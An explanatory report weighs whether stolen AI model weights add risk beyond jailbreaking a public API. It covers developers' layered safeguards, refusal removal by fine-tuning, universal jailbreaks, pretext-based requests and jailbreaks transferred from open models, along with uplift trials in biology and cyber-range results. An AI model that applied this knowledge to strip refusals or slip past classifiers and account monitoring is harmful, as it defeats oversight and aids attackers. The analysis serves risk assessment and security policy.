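# Do Stolen AI Model Weights Add Much Risk Beyond Jailbreaking?

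## What do weights give a user that an API does not?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep those models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Someone who wants such a model's help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, could jailbreak the public service by writing prompts that get past the company's safeguards. They could also steal the model itself and run a private copy with no safeguards. Developers and governments treat this theft as a serious security problem. Sceptics doubt that it adds much danger while jailbreaks are available, and the disagreement is about what a private copy lets its holder do that a customer cannot.

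### Weights and API access

A language model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous set of numbers, called weights. The program combines the weights with a user's text to work out a reply, one fragment of a word at a time. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts its training text well, and later rounds of training shape the way it answers. RAND, an American policy research institute, defines weights as "all learnable parameters derived by training the model on massive datasets". They hold everything the model has learned, including its habits. Producing them takes vast amounts of data, computing time and expert labour, but a single answer from the finished model costs very little, so anyone who copies the weights avoids most of the expense.

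Customers don't have access to that file. They use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. A chat website works the same way underneath. Because every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can screen, record or refuse it.

### A request on the developer's servers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the most capable model the company has broadly released, describes most of the path a request takes. The path starts with an account, which lets the developer link a user's messages and offer different capabilities to different users. OpenAI reserves Astra's most sensitive cyber and biological abilities for users it has vetted. Businesses that build on the API can label each customer's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one end user without cutting off everyone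 else.

When a message arrives, classifiers check it. These are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model they guard, that screen requests or answers and block those they score as harmful. OpenAI runs two in a row. A fast one picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower one checks them against a list of dangerous kinds of help and blocks anything in the high-risk categories.

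The next barrier is refusal training. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, using feedback on its answers from people or other AI systems. This behavior is stored in the weights, along with everything else the model has learned.

Screening continues while the model writes. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which read the model's internal signals instead of its text. If the signals suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check blocks or releases the answer. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on one of Google's model families, the motive for such tools is that monitors that read text can add a lot of delay and computation. The paper nonetheless reports that separate screening of inputs and outputs is now standard for frontier models, because refusal training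 does not stop all misuse.

Automated systems, unseen by users, then search the record for patterns that no single message would show, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits together. They may pass an account on for deeper review, sometimes by a person. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the possible results, from extra monitoring to suspension or a ban. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an intermediate step, in which the company makes the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that look risky. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked login details.

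Each layer of safeguards lets some misuse through. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI found that its monitoring of GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The layers are meant to catch what the others miss, and adding one can greatly reduce successful attacks. The first generation of Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

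### The same request on a private copy

NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, points out that someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machine or one rented from a cloud company, and that the developer receives no data either way. The user doesn't need an account with the developer, so the developer can't block them by closing one. No classifier reads the messages or replies unless the user installs one, and any logs belong to the user.

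According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, someone who holds a model's weights can switch off any safeguard outside the model, alter the model at will, and pass on copies, while the developer can neither monitor its use nor recall it. They give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025 and then returned to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights.

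A stolen copy of a model keeps its refusal training, which is part of the weights. An unaltered copy of Astra would therefore still refuse many requests. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, this test left out the external layers. But someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals instead of jailbreaking the model, by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on selected data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that undoing current tamper-resistant training takes dozens of examples and a matter of minutes.

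Missing knowledge is harder to get around. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it, and anyone with a copy of the weights has to supply it. The UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found such filtering more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report more mixed results across studies. Filtering has reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but one attempt on gpt-oss had no useful effect, and it is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence use much the same skills.

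On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Someone who stole that model's weights would presumably get most of what Anthropic meant to reserve for those partners.

OpenAI has published figures for a similar split. Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that an attacker could really use a software flaw) in its standard configuration, and 92% in the configuration for vetted defenders. The gap is a rough measure of the ability that the public service withholds. It probably understates the total, because the vetted configuration still blocks many requests. On a separate test of advanced cyber requests, that configuration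 fully completed only 3.5%.

The two kinds of access overlap. Some developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, so a customer can sometimes alter a model without holding its weights. Several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite used this service to bring out harmful behaviour. Someone who does hold the weights may still be observed, because large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA notes. The cloud company may then notice misuse even when the developer cannot.

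### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three types by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic creates this margin by tuning its classifiers to block many such requests along with the dangerous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of it.

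The case that prompted this classification shows that a jailbreak's label can have serious consequences. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 placed export controls on both of Anthropic's new models, which took them off the market until the end of the month. Anthropic judged the jailbreak minor. Every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. That is good evidence about this one technique, though it comes from the company whose models were restricted.

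Universal jailbreaks get most of the attention because a serious attack takes many requests. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyber operation takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. A universal jailbreak carries over from request to request. Without one, an attacker would have to invent a new trick for each exchange, which would take steeply increasing effort and produce worse work. Definitions differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's outside testers first had to get prohibited answers on "multiple examples", and OpenAI then tried the technique on long hacking benchmarks. Anthropic has instead drafted a graded scale that scores a jailbreak on its breadth, the gain in capability, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it.

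On that draft scale, a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools rates zero, however broad it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have been dangerous, but finding it today would add nothing because every scanner detects it. Sceptics apply the same test to stolen weights when they ask about marginal risk, which is the risk a stolen copy adds beyond what attackers could already do by the best other means.

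A good universal jailbreak is the sceptics' best candidate for those other means. Anthropic researchers wrote in 2025, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, that "universal jailbreaks effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards". That is a fair description of the answers the model gives while the jailbreak works, but the attacker still needs an account, and the provider can still log its use and ban it. Stealing the weights would gain an attacker little if a jailbreak removed these controls too.

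### Stolen and published weights

Developers of open-weight models put the weights online for anyone to download. A person who downloads them can do everything a thief could do with a stolen file, but the two cases differ in how many people have the file and who knows about it. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. A stolen model might have a single holder, who has strong reasons to keep it secret, and the developer might not know that a copy exists.

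Nobody publishes experiments on stolen frontier models, so nearly all the evidence about what people can do with weights comes from open-weight models. This evidence is useful for judging techniques, because removing refusals is the same sort of operation on a downloaded file as on a stolen one, and the developer can't patch the result in either case. It is a weaker guide to what people with stolen weights will do in practice.

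One difficulty is that a stolen frontier model may need a rack of specialised chips or more, while many open-weight models are small enough to run on modest equipment. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that even a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. An attacker who wants the model for private use needs far less capacity, but still has to obtain the hardware.

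A published model also comes with instructions and working software, which a thief may not have. Banerjee thinks a thief could learn little from the weights beyond the model's architecture. Rebuilding the code that runs them could take a skilled team months, or much longer if the design is unusual. But an intruder who can reach the weights can quite possibly reach the code too.

Thousands of modified open-weight models with their safeguards disabled are also already in circulation, so the typical misuser of an open model downloads one that someone else modified. A thief has no community to rely on and must disable the safeguards alone. Counts of how often people abuse open models are therefore weak evidence of how often thieves would abuse stolen ones.

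Theft looks worse than open release in two further ways. Open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, according to the estimates that Casper and colleagues cite, so a stolen model could be more capable than anything available for download. Also, a developer who plans to publish the weights can prepare by filtering the training data or testing what the model does after malicious fine-tuning. A developer who expects the weights to stay on its own servers has less reason to take those precautions, and may have relied on external safeguards that don't come with the weights.

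### The two routes side by side

People who think stolen weights add serious risk claim that a private copy has five advantages over an API. The table lists these claims before any assessment of the evidence.

| | Jailbreak through the API | Private copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Works until some layer blocks it; answers may be worse than usual | Answers every request at full ability once the holder has removed refusals |
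| Customisation | Prompts, plus whatever fine-tuning the developer sells | Any further training or alteration |
| Scale | Price, account limits and bans set the ceiling | Only the holder's hardware sets the ceiling |
| Visibility | The developer can log and review requests | The developer sees nothing; a cloud company might see something |
| Duration | Ends when the developer patches the gap or closes the account | Lasts as long as the file does |

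## What is the argument that weights add little?

Sceptics argue that someone who steals a model's weights can do little more harm than they could with a customer account and a good jailbreak. They can hold this view and still accept that frontier models are dangerous. Their argument has four steps.

1. A model can help an attacker only as far as its abilities go. This capability ceiling is the same for a customer and for someone with a private copy.
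2. Serious harm also takes materials, skill, money and access to a target, and the weights supply none of them.
3. A determined attacker without the weights can jailbreak the public service, turn to another firm's model with weaker safeguards, or download an open-weight model.
4. Stolen weights therefore add only a small risk.

A group that wants to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory, the right materials and people who can handle them. Without these, written advice won't help it much, whether the advice comes from a company's servers or from a stolen model on the group's own computer. If the group does have them, a jailbroken model can give it whatever written advice it still needs. On this view, a stolen model helps only groups that have everything else but can't manage a jailbreak, and such groups must be rare.

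### Marginal risk

"Small" here means small compared with what the attacker could do anyway. Let R be the harm to expect from one attacker in a year: the chance of each possible attack multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all the attacks. Then:

marginal risk = R(weights) − R(best alternative)

The best alternative is the same model under a jailbreak, another firm's model, or an open-weight model, whichever gives the highest R. R(weights) is the value for an attacker who already has the weights, so it excludes the difficulty of stealing them. The numbers in this table are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

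| Situation | Stolen weights | Same model, jailbroken | Another firm's model | Open-weight model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 95 | 80 | 70 | 5 |
| Every model becomes twice as dangerous | 200 | 190 | 160 | 140 | 10 |
| Only this developer's safeguards improve | 100 | 30 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Models become twice as dangerous and both firms' safeguards improve | 200 | 60 | 50 | 140 | 60 |
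| The same, but open-weight models stand still | 200 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 130 |

The sceptics describe the starting point, where both routes are very dangerous but the marginal risk is only 5. Doubling the danger of every model only doubles that figure. If one developer improves its safeguards, the attacker moves to the other developer, and the marginal risk rises to at most 20. It grows much more when models become more capable while safeguards improve across the industry, reaching 12 times its starting value in the fourth row and 26 times in the last.

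Part of that growth comes from the attacker's alternatives getting worse, which is good news. In the last row, an attacker without the weights can do less harm than at the start (70 instead of 95), even though the frontier models are twice as dangerous. But when a developer improves its safeguards, it also gives attackers more reason to steal its weights.

Nobody has real figures to put in such a table. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that, even with a perfect forecast of models' future capabilities, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

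### The dispute over published weights

Most of the argument comes from a dispute about whether companies should publish their weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, objected that warnings about open-weight models rarely compared them with anything. A model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so does the internet. They proposed a six-step framework, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

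1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Establish which defences already deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The fourth step contains an early form of the jailbreak premise. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that anyone who compares an open-weight model with an API must check how good the API's safeguards are, rather than assume that a closed model is safe.

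They then assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine the marginal risk in most areas, which is a weaker claim than saying that the risk is low. They reached firmer, though still preliminary, verdicts on two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They also knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open-weight model. A company that serves a closed model can watch for such searches, but it would struggle to tell an attacker from a security professional, because both make much the same requests.

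They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and others with no expertise can then run the altered model on a phone or laptop. Most of the sceptical argument fails in this case because the harm needs no scarce materials and the altered model produces images that a company's image service can refuse to make.

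The low rating for vulnerability searches was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Those assumptions date from February 2024, and OpenAI has since published exploit-writing results for Astra that are a good reason to repeat the analysis.

The US government adopted the same approach. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report on open-weight models, counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from weights that are already public. On that basis, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights at that stage.

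NTIA was less sure about the jailbreak premise than its recommendation might suggest. NTIA's *Public Safety* concedes that experts know little about how well different safeguards work, and that those on closed models might give significant extra protection. It also warns that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another. The same reasoning applies to theft. If every developer excused poor security by pointing to a competitor's weak safeguards, each could truthfully call its own marginal risk small while all the weaknesses remained.

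### The claim that open models add little

In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) went further than Kapoor and colleagues. They argued in favour of open models and made nearly every part of the sceptical case. They accepted that closed models usually do better in safety tests, but noted that jailbreaks also work on closed models and that customers can remove some safeguards through developers' fine-tuning services. They therefore doubted that closed models are definitely safer, and predicted that the gap would narrow as jailbreaks improve.

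They also stated the premise about practical obstacles most clearly. The capacity to act on information is what matters, they wrote, and it "is the same for open and close source models". They distinguished online threats, such as fraud and hacking, from threats that need physical materials, such as biological and nuclear weapons. For physical threats, they argued, the main obstacle is buying, moving and assembling things that governments and suppliers watch closely, not getting information, and AI does little to help with that.

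Their case on cyberattacks rested more on the limits of what AI could do. New exploits for unknown flaws are rare and can sell for more than $100,000, so people have a strong incentive to look for them with AI, yet they saw no evidence that AI could find them. They thought models did poorly outside the range of their training data. An attacker using variations on known exploits would have to scan large numbers of machines for outdated software, and existing security tools would probably detect the scanning. They concluded that advanced open models "add little additional risk" in cybersecurity, and that AI was even less useful for biological weapons.

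The biological example depends on evidence about how much models help people in practice, including uplift trials. The cyber example is less convincing now than when it was written. Writing a working exploit for a flaw isn't the same as discovering the flaw, but Astra's results are hard to reconcile with the view that models can only rehash old attacks. Eiras and colleagues acknowledged that future progress might change both examples.

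### Clever pretexts

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes an inexpensive way to remove the refusals from one of Meta's open-weight models. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked what an attacker would gain from this, whether the weights were published or stolen, when someone who wants ransomware can give a chatbot an innocent reason for needing each piece of code. The reader thought such pretexts would be much harder to stop than jailbreaks that rely on specially crafted text.

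A respondent suspected that finding a pretext that would get a model to help with anthrax, or with a threat of mass violence, would take a very long time or be close to impossible. The crafted jailbreaks of the time were unreliable and could distort the meaning of a request, and future models might detect disguises that worked on current ones. The reader agreed about anthrax but not about every kind of request, and suspected that weights were already more useful than pretexts and that the gap would grow as models improved. It was unclear whether stolen weights would matter soon or only a generation or two later.

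The jailbreak premise is therefore strongest when a harmful request looks like an ordinary one, as with much computer code, because a pretext works in those cases. It works badly when almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask. Kapoor and colleagues had the same difficulty of telling harmful requests from ordinary ones in mind when they discussed vulnerability searches.

The reader and Eiras et al. made opposite predictions about the gap between the two routes. Anthropic's first classifiers stopped most jailbreak attempts, which supports the reader's prediction. That doesn't settle the matter, because a determined attacker needs only one working jailbreak, and how much it takes to find one is a separate question.

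### From published to stolen weights

Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA discussed only published weights. Eiras and colleagues mostly did too, although they mentioned that hackers or insiders can leak a closed model, and gave the example of a model from the French company Mistral that an early customer leaked. None of them assessed theft, so sceptics who apply these works to stolen weights are extending them to a new case.

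The extension to stolen weights is shaky because Eiras and colleagues were comparing closed models with open ones that performed worse. An attacker in 2024 could have got more from a jailbroken closed model than from a weaker model with no safeguards, so publishing the weaker model might have added no risk. A stolen frontier model is the same model that customers use. Given enough hardware, the thief can do anything with it that a customer can, so the marginal risk over a jailbreak of that model can't be negative, and it can be small only if the jailbreak is very good.

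Much of the harm from fake sexual images comes from the many amateurs who can use a published model, so a thief who keeps a stolen model private would cause far less of it.

### An early opposing view

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. Like the two 2024 papers, it is about publication, but a footnote predicts frequent leaks. Weights fit in fairly small files, and those of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers.

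They used much the same test as the sceptics. One factor they considered, taken from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, was "counterfactual possession", meaning how likely an attacker is to get the same thing without publication. The more likely that is, the less publication matters. They reached a different conclusion from the sceptics because they thought an API restricted attackers in ways that a downloaded model didn't. A company can inspect the data that a customer uses for fine-tuning and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

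Seger and colleagues also challenged the idea that a model's capabilities have a fixed ceiling. Fine-tuning can add dangerous abilities as well as remove refusals, and may leave a model more dangerous than it was before its developer made it safe. They admitted that adding abilities is harder than disabling a filter, since it takes suitable data, computing power and technical expertise.

On practical obstacles, they estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while a 750-word prompt cost at most 6 cents to run. Some attacks might need only a few answers, for instance if one of them revealed a critical flaw in a piece of infrastructure. But they accepted that 2023 models arguably didn't pose the most extreme risks, so their case was mostly about future models.

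Researchers have used open-weight models to develop jailbreaks that also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Access to one model's weights can therefore make other models easier to jailbreak. If a thief used a stolen copy to find jailbreaks for the public service and then shared them, the gap in risk between stealing the weights and jailbreaking the service would shrink because the service had become more dangerous, so a small marginal risk would not be reassuring.

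### What each premise contributes

The formula can also be written with a share. Let s be the fraction of R(weights) that the best alternative would give the attacker. Then:

marginal risk = R(weights) × (1 − s)

A low capability ceiling and hard practical obstacles both reduce R(weights), and therefore the marginal risk, but they don't show that s is close to 1. If stolen weights scored 2 and the best alternative 0.5, the marginal risk would be a negligible 1.5, yet the weights would be four times as dangerous as the alternative. Someone who relies only on the ceiling and the obstacles is arguing that all AI misuse is a minor problem. That argument would make the safeguards on public models nearly pointless too, and it would no longer hold once models became capable enough.

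The comparison between the two routes therefore depends on premise 3, that good alternatives are available. The 2024 papers supported this premise mainly by showing that jailbreaks exist, which proves only that s is above zero. For s to be near 1, a jailbreak has to keep working for a whole project and give answers about as good as those of a model without safeguards.

Most replies to the sceptics challenge premise 3. If jailbroken answers are unreliable, or the developer can patch the jailbreak, then jailbreaking is a weaker substitute for stolen weights than the sceptics suppose. Stealth and scale also count against premise 3, because a developer can spot a customer's misuse and close the account. They weaken premise 2, on practical obstacles, as well, because the danger of getting caught is one of those obstacles, and many copies of a model working at once might replace some of the skilled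 people an attacker would otherwise have to hire. Customisation is the main challenge to premise 1, since fine-tuning may make a private copy more capable than the version customers can use.

Sceptics have a good answer to several of these replies: open-weight models. Anyone can download one, run it in private, alter it and keep it permanently, so a stolen model has no advantage in stealth, customisation or permanence. The thief's advantage over someone with an open-weight model is mainly greater capability, and its size depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

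## Do limited capability and practical obstacles hold back both kinds of attacker?

The first two premises of the sceptics' argument look strongest in biology. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus has to keep cells alive, assemble DNA and avoid contaminating either, and a chatbot can't do any of that for them. The premises look weaker for hacking, because the model can carry out much of the attack itself.

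### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

RAND and OpenAI each ran a study in 2024 on whether AI helps people plan a biological attack, and neither found a statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date and the participants only wrote plans and answers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no experience of laboratory work, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, both groups worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic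 sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff taught them safety but no technique, so participants had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

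The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants had something closer to a private copy than an ordinary customer gets. The models presumably kept their refusal training, but routine laboratory tasks like these are unlikely to trigger refusals, so safeguards probably don't explain the poor results. The trial is evidence about how much a model helps a novice, which matters equally for jailbreaking and stolen weights. It didn't compare a jailbroken model with one that had no safeguards.

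### What the trial can and cannot exclude

A null result means the researchers found no difference they could confidently distinguish from chance. There were only nine successes in total, so chance could have had a large effect on the comparison, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 1.6% to 17% with AI, so the models could have been a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

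Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were far harder than any of them expected, so the trial was too small. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

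They then pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including a preliminary exercise in measuring liquids and a final one in measuring RNA. From this they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis uses far more of the evidence than the main result, but it deserves less weight because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

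A fivefold advantage therefore looks very unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models, but a doubling does not. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives forecasters' rough estimate of the effect outside the laboratory. If a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold advantage, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely. They evidently think other obstacles would offset much of the advantage, though a doubled risk of an epidemic would still be very serious.

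The trial did not really test the premise about materials, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with supplies provided. The DNA assembly was also simpler than usual. A novice working alone would have to buy the equipment, obtain restricted materials without attracting attention, and join all the steps together. The trial's success rates therefore probably overstate what novices could do alone, but nobody measured whether a model would help with the parts the trial left out.

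### Tacit knowledge

Models help novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI roughly quadrupled novices' odds of answering correctly and raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The one exception was a set of long-form virology tasks, where novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it.

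The usual explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising and find hard to put into words. For instance, a trained biologist can tell by looking that cells are unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work.

But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill, yet 55.3% of the internet group and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, with the AI group finishing about six days sooner. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which required the models to analyse sequences and recommend fragments and chemicals. The models often recommended the wrong ones, so their limited ability was at least partly what stopped the novices.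 This supports the premise about a capability ceiling for 2025, but better models could remove this obstacle even if novices' manual skills didn't improve.

Participants may also have got less help from the models than the models could have given. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. The AI group's confidence in the models fell over the eight weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Even so, more of the AI group than of the internet group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Given more time, some of them might have finished.

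One of the trial's senior authors discussed how to interpret it in *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.) The result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. But the author warned that such trials might underestimate what people can do once they have learned to use a model well or built tools around it. The trial also covered only one threat, a novice attempting unfamiliar laboratory work. Trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, and nobody appears to have published one. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models either.

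### Experts with a 2026 model

The closest substitutes are the exercises in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The participants worked on paper, mostly with an early version of the model from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known weapon of catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, partly as a precaution, since it finds the question hard to settle. It judges the model to fall short of CB-2, but much less clearly than earlier models did. It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced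 threat actors".

The best evidence for that claim comes from a benign exercise in protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a specialist had produced better plans than any of the teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

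The exercise had only six teams, and all of them used the model, so the results can't show how large the specialists' lead would have been without the model. No one tested the plans in a laboratory. The exercise is suggestive evidence that a model can make up for missing expertise, but it comes from a company assessing its own product.

In a separate exercise, five teams planned a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. They reported the least in acquiring materials and producing the agent, where Eiras and colleagues had located the main obstacles. Every plan had critical gaps. Outside this exercise, expert reviewers found that the model tended to propose elaborate designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that it made errors that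 would ruin a project if nobody caught them.

Anthropic found that users with more expertise benefited more from the model. They could spot its mistakes and ask better questions, while its protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. This counts against the sceptics' argument, because practical obstacles hold back novices, who gain least from the model, but do much less to stop a group that already has a laboratory and trained staff. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes, and argues that access to a frontier model's full abilities could speed up those programmes.

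A state that stole a model like Mythos 5.1 would gain fast, knowledgeable help, but would still need its leading scientists to develop novel weapons. When Anthropic assessed the model in September 2026, it again placed it below CB-2, with some uncertainty, and described rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing such weapons.

The system card also suggests that customers and thieves may not face the same capability ceiling. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In its apps, a blocked question goes to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. A customer reaches the same ceiling as a thief only with a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to answer without much loss of performance. A thief might also raise the ceiling by training the model further, which OpenAI has tested on one of its own open-weight models.

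### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

In hacking, a model's output can be the harmful act itself. A model connected to suitable tools can run a command, read the error message and try again within seconds. Nobody has to carry out its instructions by hand, and a failed attempt may waste some computing time rather than a week of lab work and a batch of cells.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 linked steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

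No model had finished the range before April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, then finished it in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The June figures for Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's system card. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

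| Model and month of report | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not completed |

The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, with only ten attempts each. The newer version's success on the second range makes a real improvement more likely. Performance was still rising when the models reached AISI's limit on how much text they could process, so an attacker who spent more on computing might do better.

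Anthropic asked its models to write exploits for flaws that had already been fixed in the Firefox browser, in a test environment without some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos 5 produced a complete working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Like Astra's exploit results, these greatly weaken the 2024 argument that models can't do much in a cyberattack. They also matter for the claim about a shared ceiling. Fable 5's classifiers detect nearly all such work and Opus 4.8 takes over, so customers get about Opus 4.8's level of help. Someone with the weights would start at Mythos 5's level.

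### Defences, access and payment

AISI's ranges are easier than most real targets in some important ways. The software records suspicious activity, but there are no defenders to respond to it, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

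A newer range called "Doing Life" gives some idea of how much ordinary precautions help. It resembles "The Last Ones" but runs antivirus software on every machine, disables old and insecure network protocols, and protects traffic against tampering. No model had completed it by June 2026, but the best had reached step 21 of 23, so these measures may only delay a capable model. The range still has no human defenders.

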